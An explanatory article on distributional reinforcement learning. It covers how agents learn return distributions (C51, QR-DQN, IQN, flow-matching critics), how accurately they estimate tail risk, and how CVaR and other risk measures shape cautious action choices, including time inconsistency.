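# Distributional reinforcement learning and the accuracy of the tail estimates that risk-averse agents depend on

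## Returns, averages and measures of risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect reward. Ordinarily, the agent learns to predict the average total reward from each course of action. In distributional reinforcement learning, it learns to predict the whole probability distribution of that total. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) is the first comprehensive guide to the field. A cautious agent can use the predicted distribution to rank actions by how badly they may turn out, rather than by their average reward. How well this works depends on how accurately the agent estimates rare bad outcomes, which are the outcomes it has seen least often.

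### What an average leaves out

The usual model of the problem is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, which is a description of everything in the situation that bears on what happens next. It takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and moves to a new state. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, and a policy may itself involve chance. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes distant rewards count for less, and the discounted sum of all rewards from a given moment on is the return:

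$$Z = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return.

*An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2024) lists three sources of randomness in this sum: the policy's choice of actions, the moves from state to state, and the rewards themselves. Two runs from the same state under the same policy can therefore produce very different returns. Most algorithms keep only the mean return. The mean return from a state is that state's value, and the mean return from taking a particular action there and then following the policy is that action's Q value. A risk-neutral agent takes the action with the highest Q value.

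*When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) describes a test environment in which average rewards hide differences in risk. The agent walks down a corridor of ten steps, and at each step it chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and a fair coin flip that pays either $0.5 + g$ or $0.5 - g$. The size of the gamble, $g$, varies from column to column and goes up to 2, at which point the coin pays either 2.5 or -1.5. Both actions are worth 0.5 on average, whatever $g$ is. An agent that has learned only the averages, even perfectly, therefore assigns both actions the same value, and no decision rule that uses only those values can prefer the steady reward to the gamble.

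A policy with the best average return can still do serious harm in rare cases. Marthe (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Planning in Markov Decision Processes*, gives the examples of a treatment that has the best average recovery rate but severely harms a small group of patients, and a self-driving car that saves travel time on average but causes more collisions in rare situations. A designer can rewrite the rewards, for instance by adding a heavy penalty for collisions, but Marthe points out that rewards which capture such constraints precisely are notoriously hard to write and may lead to unintended behaviour. The alternative is to keep the rewards and have the agent maximise some other number computed from the return distribution instead of the mean. The rule for computing that number is called a risk measure.

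### Quantiles, value-at-risk and CVaR

Write $F(z)$ for the probability that the return is $z$ or less. The quantile at level $u$ is the smallest return at which this probability reaches $u$:

$$F^{-1}(u) = \inf\{z : F(z) \ge u\}$$

The quantile at 0.5 is the median. Value-at-risk, or VaR, is simply a low quantile put to use as a risk measure, $\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = F^{-1}(\alpha)$, with $\alpha$ at 5% or 10%, say. Conditional value-at-risk, CVaR, is the average of all the quantiles from the bottom of the distribution up to that level:

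$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

In words, it is the mean return in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. As Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, note, $\alpha = 1$ gives back the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0 the measure approaches the worst possible return. So $\alpha$ works as a dial for caution. (Finance texts usually count losses, so that the bad end of the distribution is its upper tail, and they state a confidence level; their 90% is the $\alpha$ of 10% here.)

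VaR and CVaR depend on different parts of the return distribution. VaR depends on a single point, so it does not change when the returns below that point get worse. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) illustrates this with a trader who sells options that will almost certainly expire worthless and holds nothing in reserve in case they do not. The trader nearly always keeps the premium but on rare occasions takes an enormous loss, which VaR at an ordinary level does not reflect. CVaR does reflect it, because it averages all the returns below the cut-off, and only those. CVaR is also a coherent measure, meaning that it satisfies a short list of axioms. VaR fails the one that requires the risk of two positions held together to be no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

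Sarykalin and colleagues warn that this advantage also makes CVaR harder to estimate than VaR, which disregards the tail, and that a CVaR figure "may be quite misleading" without a good model of the tail. They cite simulations by Yamai and Yoshiba, who repeatedly estimated both measures from samples of 1,000 outcomes. The errors were similar for a portfolio with nearly normal losses, but the CVaR estimates were significantly worse for a portfolio of options far from the market price, where the tail is fat. As Sarykalin and colleagues point out, the comparison is not quite fair, because at the same confidence level the two measures describe different parts of the distribution. In one credit portfolio, CVaR at 95% confidence was equal to VaR at 99%. Still, an accurate CVaR estimate requires an accurate model of the tail at any confidence level.

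### Other ways to penalise risk

A variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the return's variance from its mean. It uses the whole distribution and penalizes returns above the mean as much as returns equally far below it. According to *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), practitioners in manufacturing and process control still prefer it because they already define variability as variance.

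Spectral risk measures generalise CVaR. They average the quantiles under a weight function $\phi$ that integrates to 1 and never increases from the bad end to the good end:

$$\text{SRM}_\phi(Z) = \int_0^1 F^{-1}(u)\,\phi(u)\,du$$

CVaR is the case in which $\phi$ equals $1/\alpha$ up to level $\alpha$ and zero beyond. A designer who wants good outcomes to count as well can mix CVaR with the mean. Moghimi and Ku (2025) also list several smoother weightings in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*. They note that the distortion risk measures common in distributional reinforcement learning are equivalent to spectral risk measures if the distortion function is concave, with $\phi$ as its slope.

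An expected-utility agent maximises the mean of $f(Z)$, where $f$ is a concave function of the return $Z$. Because $f$ flattens as returns rise, a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it. The mean includes every outcome but gives bad ones more influence. The best-known case in this literature is the exponential utility, which Howard and Matheson introduced to Markov decision processes. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) writes it as $\frac{1}{\beta}(1 - e^{-\beta x})$, where a larger $\beta$ means more caution.

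### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action that always returns 15 and a risky one that returns 20 with probability 0.96 and -80 with probability 0.04. The risky action's mean return is $0.96 \times 20 - 0.04 \times 80 = 16$, so a risk-neutral agent chooses it.

Now take CVaR at 10%. For the safe action it is 15. For the risky action the worst tenth of cases consists of the disaster, which fills 4 points of the 10, and of ordinary outcomes, which fill the other 6:

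$$\text{CVaR}_{0.1} = \frac{0.04 \times (-80) + 0.06 \times 20}{0.10} = -20$$

A cautious agent compares 15 with -20 and stays safe.

CVaR equals the mean of the returns below VaR when the distribution is continuous, and it is often defined that way, but this shortcut can fail when the distribution is discrete. In this example, VaR at 10% is 20. The mean of the returns strictly below 20 is -80, and the mean of the returns at or below 20 is 16, but neither is the CVaR. The probability of the outcome 20 straddles the 10% mark, and only the part inside the worst 10% counts. *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions* (Oliveira, 2026) includes a similar example with losses, where the shortcut gives 20 and the exact value is 30. This matters in distributional reinforcement learning because agents commonly store a return distribution as a finite set of points.

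Variance counts deviations above and below the mean equally. Suppose a third action returns 12 with probability 0.96 and 112 with probability 0.04. Its mean is 16 and its variance is 384, the same as the risky action's, so any variance penalty scores the two equally, even though the risky action carries a small chance of a large loss and the third a small chance of a large gain. Their CVaRs at 10% differ, at -20 for the risky action and 12 for the third.

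### The right preference with the wrong estimate

So far the agent has known the odds. A learning agent has to estimate them. Let $p$ be its estimate of the probability of disaster, and suppose that it has everything else right. For any $p$ up to 0.1, the CVaR it computes for the risky action is

$$\frac{p \times (-80) + (0.1 - p) \times 20}{0.1} = 20 - 1000p$$

This exceeds 15 whenever $p$ is below 0.005. An agent that estimates the chance of disaster at 4 in 1,000, when it is really 40 in 1,000, computes a CVaR of 16 and takes the gamble. The agent still ranks actions by the worst tenth of outcomes, as its designer intended, but it correctly applies that rule to an incorrect distribution.

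Other measures have their own break-even points. The parameters in the table are illustrative. The safe action is worth 15 under every rule. The value for exponential utility is the certain return that the agent would find as good as the gamble.

| Rule | What it depends on | Risky action at the true odds | Agent gambles if its $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | all outcomes, by probability | 16 | 0.05 |
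| VaR at 10% | one quantile | 20 | 0.10 |
| CVaR at 10% | the worst tenth | -20 | 0.005 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 10% | all outcomes, the worst tenth most | -2 | 0.009 |
| Mean minus 0.01 × variance | all outcomes, both sides of the mean | 12.2 | 0.025 |
| Exponential utility, $\beta = 0.05$ | all outcomes, bad ones with extra force | -18.6 | 0.002 |

An agent using VaR at 10% takes the gamble at the true odds and would keep taking it until disasters made up a tenth of all cases. The rules that reject the gamble require a much more precise estimate of $p$. When $p$ rises by one percentage point, the mean of the risky action falls by 1 and its CVaR at 10% falls by 10. In general, for $p$ no larger than $\alpha$, the CVaR is $20 - 100p/\alpha$, so lowering $\alpha$ to make the agent more cautious magnifies any error in the estimate of $p$ by $1/\alpha$. The break-even point is $p = 0.05\alpha$,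 which means that an agent guarding against the worst 1% of outcomes has to know whether disaster strikes more or less often than once in 2,000 tries.

Making an agent more cautious sometimes compensates for an estimate that is too optimistic. An agent that believes the risky action ends in disaster 4 times per 1,000 takes it at an $\alpha$ of 10%, but at 5% it computes a CVaR of 12 and declines. However, the same agent then also avoids other gambles whose odds it has estimated correctly. Extra caution doesn't help an agent that estimates the chance of disaster as zero. It expects the risky action to return 20 every time, so the CVaR is 20 at every level and changing $\alpha$ doesn't change the choice. Prasad states the general condition: if one action's distribution is at least as good as the other's at every quantile, then every risk measure that respects "more is better" ranks the two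 in the same order. Preferences about risk can therefore alter a choice only if the quantile curves cross. At the true odds they do cross, because the risky action is worse in the bottom 4% of cases and better in the rest. If the estimate leaves out the disaster, the curves no longer cross, and the agent takes the risky action however risk-averse it is.

An agent that overestimates how often disasters happen is too cautious. If they happen once in 1,000 tries and the agent estimates 20 in 1,000, it computes a CVaR of 0 instead of the correct 19, and turns down an action that is better by its own standard.

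A risk-neutral agent with perfect knowledge of the odds and a cautious agent that underestimates the danger both take the gamble, so their behaviour is hard to tell apart. Gagne and Dayan found a related ambiguity in people when they reanalysed the choices of 792 participants in a task with two successive decisions per trial and slowly drifting reward probabilities. A model with a CVaR preference fitted slightly better on average than a risk-neutral one, but it was the better model for only 40% of the participants. For the clearly risk-averse participants, the risk-neutral model fitted the same choices with slow learning and a habit of repeating the last action. Gagne and Dayan then simulated choosers with known risk aversion and no such habit. When the risk-neutral model was fitted to their choices, it again represented the effects of risk aversion as a habit of repeating actions and as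 learning rates that were too low.

One can inspect an artificial agent's estimate directly instead of inferring it from the agent's choices. Prasad compares the distribution the agent has learned for a given state and action with the one the environment produces when the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. A risk measure uses the learned distribution, but the designer cares about the actual one. The learned distribution can have probabilities that sum to one and a plausible spread without corresponding to real outcomes. Prasad names several possible causes, including approximation error, noise in training, and bootstrapping, which means training a prediction toward a target that includes the agent's own later predictions.

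## How an agent learns a return distribution

The most direct way to learn a return distribution is to run the policy many times from the same state and record the total reward each time. In a large environment, an agent rarely visits the same state often enough to do this, so it bootstraps, using its own prediction for the next state in place of the rewards that follow the first one. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) uses Sutton and Barto's phrase to describe this as learning "a guess from a guess".

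### The distributional Bellman equation

Ordinary value learning rests on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its average reward plus the discounted average value of whatever follows. The distributional version drops the averages:

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma Z(S',A')$$

The $D$ over the equals sign means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. On the right-hand side, the reward, the next state $S'$, the next action $A'$ and the return from there on are all random. Operations researchers worked with equations like this in the 1970s and 1980s. Bellemare and colleagues built a deep learning algorithm on this one and argued that the distribution is worth learning even for an agent that only maximises the mean.

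One update runs as follows.

1. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, or draws a stored record of having done so, and notes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. It chooses a next action $a'$ by its policy and looks up the predicted return distribution for $s'$ and $a'$. Deep learning agents usually take this prediction from an older copy of the network, the target network, so that the target does not move with every training step.
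3. It multiplies every return in that distribution by $\gamma$ and adds $r$, which shrinks the distribution towards zero and then shifts it.
4. It projects the result into the form that the critic can store.
5. It moves its prediction for $s$ and $a$ a little way towards the projected target.

Ordinary value learning has no equivalent of the fourth step because its target is a single number. Suppose a critic stores one probability for each of the returns -10, -5, 0, 5 and 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1, these points move to -8, -3.5, 1, 5.5 and 10, and only 10 is a return for which the critic stores a probability. Storing all the new points exactly would soon become impractical, because each state needs points for the returns of every state that can follow it. If each state has three possible successors and each successor starts with five points, one round of updates can produce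 15 points per state, and six rounds can produce 3,645.

A single transition also shows the agent only one of the possible next states, whereas the true return distribution is a mixture over all of them. The agent therefore needs a training loss under which many small steps towards single-successor targets add up to a step towards the mixture. The Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average gap between the quantiles of two distributions, lacks this property. For example, if two successors are equally likely, and the return is always 0 from one and always 10 from the other, a correct critic gives each return a probability of one half. Its average distance from the two targets is 5. A critic that puts all its probability on 5 has the same average distance, so the loss does not favour the correct distribution over one that wrongly treats the return as certain.

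### Categorical learning: C51

C51, the algorithm of Bellemare and colleagues, fixes the possible returns in advance and learns their probabilities. It is named after its 51 fixed returns, called atoms, which they spaced evenly between -10 and 10. For each action, the network outputs 51 scores, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities.

To project a shifted point, C51 splits its probability between the two nearest atoms, and the closer atom gets the larger share. Points beyond the range go to the atom at the end. If $m_i$ is the resulting target probability of atom $i$ and $p_i$ the predicted one, the loss is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers:

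$$L = -\sum_i m_i \log p_i(s,a)$$

Averaged over many transitions, this loss is smallest when each $p_i$ equals the average of $m_i$ over those transitions, so the learned distribution weights next states by how often they occur.

With $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the five-atom critic from the earlier example predicts that the next state returns -10 with probability 0.2, 0 with probability 0.4 and 10 with probability 0.4. Multiplying these returns by $\gamma$ and adding $r$ gives -8, 1 and 10. The point -8 lies two units from -10 and three from -5, so three fifths of its probability goes to -10 and two fifths to -5. Four fifths of the probability at 1 goes to 0 and one fifth to 5. The critic's current prediction for $s$ and $a$ is uniform, and the last row of the table shows this prediction after one gradient step of size 1 on the five scores.

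| Atom | -10 | -5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state's probabilities | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Projected target | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Prediction before | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Prediction after | 0.183 | 0.176 | 0.223 | 0.176 | 0.242 |

The next state's mean return is 2, and the mean of the projected target is $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$. The projection preserves the mean as long as no point falls outside the range, but it spreads the distribution out. The target gives 12% probability to a return of -10, although the worst shifted return was -8.

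### Quantile regression: QR-DQN

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) reversed this arrangement in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*. Their critic gives each of $N$ points the same fixed probability, $1/N$, and learns where the points lie, so the designer no longer has to guess the range of returns. Placing each point at the middle of its slice of probability minimizes the 1-Wasserstein distance to the distribution being approximated, so the $i$-th point estimates the quantile at level $u_i = (2i-1)/2N$. With the 200 points they used on Atari games, the lowest level is 0.25%.

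The points learn through the pinball loss. For a quantile level $u$, an estimate $\theta$ and a sampled target $y$, write the error as $\delta = y - \theta$. The loss is

$$\rho_u(\delta) = \delta\,\big(u - \mathbf{1}\{\delta < 0\}\big)$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\delta<0\}$ equals 1 if the target lies below the estimate and 0 otherwise. At $u = 0.1$, an estimate that is too high costs 0.9 per unit of error and one that is too low costs 0.1. A target below the estimate therefore pushes it down with a force of 0.9, and a target above it pushes it up with a force of 0.1. The pushes cancel when one target in ten falls below the estimate, and the value at which that happens is the 10% quantile. In symbols, the slope of the average loss is

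$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\rho_u(Y-\theta)] = (1-u)\,F(\theta) - u\,\big(1-F(\theta)\big) = F(\theta) - u$$

which is zero where $F(\theta) = u$.

The same transition can update a critic with five points. The next state's points are -10, 0, 0, 10 and 10, which represent the earlier distribution exactly, and the transition turns them into targets of -8, 1, 1, 10 and 10. With a step size of 1, each estimate then moves by its level minus the share of targets below it.

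| Quantile level | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted target points | -8 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Estimate before | -4 | -2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Share of targets below it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Estimate after | -4.1 | -1.9 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

If the target stayed the same, repeated small steps would bring the estimates to -8, 1, 1, 10 and 10. The update depends on how many targets lie below an estimate, but not on how far below they lie. If the worst target had been -800, the lowest estimate would still have moved from -4 to -4.1.

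QR-DQN applies this to the deep Q-network (DQN), the 2015 agent that learned to play Atari games from screen images. It compares every shifted point of the next state with every estimate for the current one and sums the losses. Dabney and colleagues suspected that the constant slope of the pinball loss near zero would hamper a neural network, so they also tried the quantile Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a threshold. The agent scored better with this loss, although the value that minimizes it is no longer exactly the quantile.

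### Any quantile level as an input: IQN

QR-DQN learns a fixed list of quantiles. The implicit quantile network (IQN) takes the quantile level as an input along with the state, so it can estimate any quantile. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) passed the level $u$ through 64 cosine waves of increasing frequency and a small learned layer, then multiplied the result element by element with the network's features of the screen image. The remaining layers output one return per action, $Z_u(s,a)$.

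At each update the agent draws $N$ random levels $u_i$ for the current state and $N'$ random levels $u'_j$ for the next one, and minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N'} \rho^{\kappa}_{u_i}\big(r + \gamma Z_{u'_j}(s',a') - Z_{u_i}(s,a)\big)$$

where $\rho^{\kappa}$ is the quantile Huber loss with threshold $\kappa$. To estimate an action's mean return, the agent averages the network's output over 32 random levels. The number of points no longer limits the resolution of the distribution, which now depends on the size of the network and the amount of training. An agent can request the 0.01% quantile from an IQN, and the network will output a number whether or not it has seen enough data to support it.

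### Flow-based critics

Critics proposed in 2025 and 2026 use flow matching, a method from generative modelling. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the motive was that policies had become highly expressive generative models but still learned from simple critics. *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics* (2025) uses flow matching for both the policy and the critic.

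A flow critic learns a velocity $v(z,t \mid s,a)$, the speed and direction in which a number $z$ should move at time $t$. Here $t$ runs from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to time in the environment. To sample a return, the critic starts from a random number $z_0$ and follows the velocity in small steps until $t = 1$. The end point is the sampled return, and repeating the procedure with new random numbers produces a distribution of returns.

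Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics*, set out the plainest training rule. The agent samples a return $z'$ for the next state from the target network and forms $y = r + \gamma z'$. It draws a starting number $z_0$ and a random time $t$, marks the point $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + ty$ on the straight line between the two, and trains the velocity at that point towards the line's slope:

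$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(v(z_t,t \mid s,a) - (y - z_0)\big)^2\Big]$$

With $r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, a sampled next return of 10 and $z_0 = -1$, the target $y$ is 10. The line from $z_0$ to $y$ has a slope of 11 and is at 4.5 halfway along. Other lines with different slopes also pass through that point, and the squared error makes the network learn the average slope there. Moving samples at these average slopes, or velocities, carries the starting distribution onto the distribution of targets. Fitting the network replaces an explicit projection.

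*Value Forcing* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts these critics by where along the path they enforce the Bellman equation. Many use it only to construct the end point $y$. One of these, *FlowCritic* (2025), builds its targets from several steps of reward. *Value Flows* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also trains the velocity at intermediate times against the next state's velocity. This gives more supervision per transition, but on its own it allows degenerate solutions, such as a velocity of zero everywhere, so *Value Flows* adds a loss on the end point.

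Zheng and colleagues found a further error in that scheme. At $t = 0$ every state should have the same standard normal distribution, with variance 1, but shrinking a standard normal by $\gamma$ leaves a variance of only $\gamma^2$. They restore the missing variance with an independent standard normal variable $N$, which fades out along the path:

$$Z_t(s,a) \overset{D}{=} t\,r + \gamma Z_t(S',A') + (1-t)\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,N$$

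At $t = 1$ this is the ordinary distributional Bellman equation. The paper reports that the distributions learned by earlier flow critics often collapse towards a single value, which would erase the tail, and that its own do not.

Li and colleagues keep the end-point loss and reduce its noise. For each transition, they draw several possible end points and average the slopes, giving more weight to end points more likely to have produced $z_t$. In their controlled tests, this cut the mean squared error of the training target by 79.7%.

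How starting numbers are paired with targets also matters. Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, point out that random pairing sends the same starting number to a low return in one update and a high one in the next. Their critic, FlowIQN, sorts both sets and pairs them in order, smallest with smallest. They prove that with this pairing the loss bounds the squared Wasserstein distance to the target, up to a constant, provided the velocity changes smoothly. The proof assumes targets drawn from the full mixture over next states, but a stored transition holds only one successor. Groom and colleagues acknowledge that in a random environment their critic therefore learns the average of the successors' quantile curves, which understates the spread. For the two successors that return 0 and 10, this average is 5 at every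 level. Their offline benchmarks have deterministic dynamics, so the effect did not arise there.

Much of this work is on offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of stored experience. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* describes distributional flow critics as largely untested in online learning, where returns change as the agent improves.

### What is proved for a fixed policy

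Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, applying the exact update to two different predictions of the return distributions reduces the largest Wasserstein distance between them, taken over all states and actions, to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Adding the same reward to both predictions leaves the distance unchanged, multiplying by $\gamma$ shrinks it, and mixing over next states cannot increase it. Such an update is called a contraction, and repeating it converges to the true return distributions from any starting point. At $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 updates remove more than 99% of the initial error. The same update is not a contraction in total variation or in the Kullback-Leibler divergence, two other common ways to compare distributions.

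The projection could in principle undo this progress. For categorical critics, *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) used the Cramér distance, which measures gaps between cumulative probabilities, to show that it does not. The paper also proved that learning from sampled transitions converges. For quantile critics, Dabney and colleagues showed that the update and projection together shrink the largest gap between quantiles at any level. In their test on a small grid world with random wind, the learned distribution approached the one they had recorded from 1,000 complete runs. Rowland, Munos and colleagues first proved in 2024 that the quantile form also converges when learning from sampled transitions.

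In all these proofs the learned distribution converges to a fixed point of the projected update, which generally differs from the true distribution. Groom and colleagues state how the errors accumulate. If each update lands within $\varepsilon$ of its exact target, the distance $d_k$ to the truth after $k$ updates obeys

$$d_{k+1} \le \gamma\, d_k + \varepsilon$$

and in the long run it can reach $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a small error per update can thus grow a hundredfold. The bound limits the error of the distribution as a whole and gives no separate assurance about its worst few per cent.

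The proofs for the categorical and quantile forms also assume a critic that keeps a separate distribution for every state. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) proved convergence for a variant that predicts using weighted sums of state features, but the performance bound is weaker than for an algorithm that learns only the value. None of these proofs covers critics that use neural networks.

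### Why improving the policy weakens the guarantee

An agent that is still learning changes its policy whenever its estimates change. If it always picks the action with the highest estimated mean, the means converge quickly to the best achievable values, but Bellemare and colleagues showed with a two-state example that the distributions may not converge.

The first state leads directly to the second, where the agent chooses between a certain return of 0 and a coin flip that pays 1.01 or -0.99. The coin flip is the better action because its mean is 0.01. Suppose the agent has every distribution right, except that in the second state it expects the coin flip to pay 0.99 or -1.01. This error is only 0.02, but it makes the estimated mean negative, so the agent prefers the certain 0. The next update carries that choice back to the first state, replacing a correct prediction of the coin flip with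 a certain return of 0. The Wasserstein error rises from 0.02 to 1, while the mean at the first state is off by only 0.01.

If the coin pays exactly 1 or -1, the two actions tie, and under some tie-breaking rules the prediction alternates forever between their return distributions. The mean stays at 0, but the CVaR at 10% switches between 0 and -1. Bellemare and colleagues proved that the predictions approach the set of distributions that sequences of optimal policies can produce. Breaking ties in a consistent order gives the update a unique fixed point. In 2017 they left open whether these instabilities arise in practice.

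### Higher scores without using the tail

Atari games made these methods popular. The table gives scores over 57 games as a percentage of a human baseline.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% |
| C51 | 701% | 178% |
| QR-DQN | 915% | 211% |
| IQN | 1019% | 218% |

The means depend heavily on a few games. Bellemare and colleagues first published a mean of 1010% for C51, then corrected it to 701% after finding that episodes of Atlantis had run past the usual 30 minutes. The IQN paper by Dabney and colleagues reports a mean of 864% and a median of 193% for QR-DQN, averaged over three training runs, instead of the original 915% and 211%.

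The improvement must come from how a neural network learns when it has to predict a distribution. All of these agents chose actions by the mean of the learned distribution, apart from occasional random moves, so the tail played no part in their choices. The target's mean was also no better than in ordinary value learning, which would have used the same value of 2.8 in the categorical example.

Bellemare and colleagues offered several conjectures. Predicting many probabilities gives the network more to learn from each transition, which may help it develop better internal features. Cross-entropy is an easy loss to minimise. Gradually mixing old and new targets may reduce the instability caused by a changing policy. Where different situations look identical on screen, a distribution is a steadier target than an average that jumps between them.

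Later tests narrowed this down only a little. Dabney and colleagues expected IQN to score roughly the same as DQN if it used just one quantile level per update, since it would then make no extra predictions. With one level, it still scored about three times as high as DQN late in training on six games, although using more levels greatly sped up early learning. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* concluded that C51's loss function alone cannot explain its performance. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observed that nearly all the experimental support came from deep networks and that it was unclear whether simpler tasks would benefit at all.

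A high score is weak evidence that an agent has learned an accurate return distribution. An agent that chooses actions by their mean returns behaves the same under any set of distributions that ranks those means in the same order, however wrong the tails are. C51 learned broad, often nearly bell-shaped distributions even on deterministic games. Bellemare and colleagues attributed the shape to repeatedly shrinking the atoms and projecting them back onto a fixed grid, but they also attributed some of the spread in Pong to reward timing that the agent could not observe.

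Groom and colleagues measured critics' accuracy separately from how well they guide policy learning. They froze one policy for a robot manipulation task, trained five kinds of critic on it, and compared the predictions for 1,578 state-action pairs with returns from actual runs. (They fault the earlier evaluation in *Value Flows* for comparing critics trained under various changing policies with the returns of yet another policy.) C51 was the most accurate, with a typical 2-Wasserstein distance of 12.2. The distance was 16.7 for IQN and 18.6 for their own FlowIQN, while Value Flows, at 54.2, was more than three times as far from the actual returns as IQN. But when the critics guided policy learning on the five tasks of the same environment, Value Flows and IQN did about equally well, succeeding in 57% and 59% of attempts. On a puzzle environment, Value Flows succeeded in 41% of attempts and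 IQN in 31%, though the results for Value Flows varied widely.

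## From a learned distribution to a cautious choice

The Atari agents ranked actions by the mean of the learned distribution. A designer can make such an agent cautious by having it rank actions by CVaR instead, without changing its critic.

### Reading CVaR off a critic

The points of a quantile critic, $\theta_1 \le \dots \le \theta_N$, all carry the same probability, so the lowest $\alpha N$ of them represent the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, and their average is the CVaR:

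$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha N}\theta_i$$

If $\alpha N$ is not a whole number, the last point gets a fractional weight. If a critic with 100 points has learned the distribution of the risky action from the first section perfectly, it stores -80 four times and 20 ninety-six times. The lowest ten points average -20, which is the exact CVaR.

With C51, the agent adds up the atoms' probabilities, starting from the lowest atom, until they reach $\alpha$, then takes the weighted average of those atoms. With IQN, it draws random quantile levels between 0 and $\alpha$, instead of between 0 and 1, and averages the network's outputs. With a flow critic, it can sample many returns and average the lowest ones. An agent with continuous actions, such as steering angles, cannot compare them one by one, so it trains a second network, the actor, to propose actions with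 a high CVaR according to the critic.

The agent uses this rule when it acts and also when it trains. Each training target needs a next action $A'$, and the agent picks the one with the highest CVaR:

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R + \gamma Z(S',A'), \qquad A' = \arg\max_{a'}\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(Z(S',a')\big)$$

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues proposed choosing actions this way when they introduced IQN. Moghimi and Ku say the approach was widely adopted because it is simple.

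### Why caution at every step can defeat itself

A designer usually cares about how the whole episode turns out. A static risk measure captures this because it is applied once, to the episode's return. The step-by-step rule instead applies CVaR again in every state, to the return from that state onwards, and the resulting policy can be far from optimal under the static measure.

*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two steps and no discounting. At each step the agent either accepts a sure loss of 5 or takes a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and -10 with probability 0.1. Its objective is to maximize CVaR at 10%.

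| Plan | Total return (probability) | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Sure loss twice | -10 (1) | -10 |
| One gamble, one sure loss | 95 (0.9), -15 (0.1) | -15 |
| Gamble twice | 200 (0.81), 90 (0.18), -20 (0.01) | 79 |

The best plan is to gamble twice, which has a CVaR of 79 (the 7.9 in the paper's main text is a misprint; the appendix has the correct value). The step-by-step agent works backwards from the second step, where the gamble has a CVaR of -10 and the sure loss is worth -5, so it plans to take the sure loss there. At the first step, gambling now and taking the sure loss later has a CVaR of -15, while two sure losses total -10. The agent therefore takes both sure losses and ends with -10 every time, even though every distribution in its calculation is exact.

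The mistake arises because a win on one gamble nearly always makes up for a loss on the other, but the agent considers only future rewards at the second step. In the worst tenth of episodes with two gambles, nine in ten episodes contain one win and one loss and still return 90. In the worst tenth of outcomes for the second gamble alone, the agent loses 10.

The same rule can make an agent abandon its own plan. In an example by Gagne and Dayan, an agent makes a move that returns 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second choice, between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and -2 with probability 0.1. At the start, a plan to take the gamble has a 10% CVaR of 0.7, and a plan to take the certain 0 has a CVaR of 0. But once the agent faces the second choice, the gamble has a CVaR of -2, so the agent takes the 0. This is called time inconsistency, because the agent's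 later choice departs from the plan that had the higher CVaR at the start.

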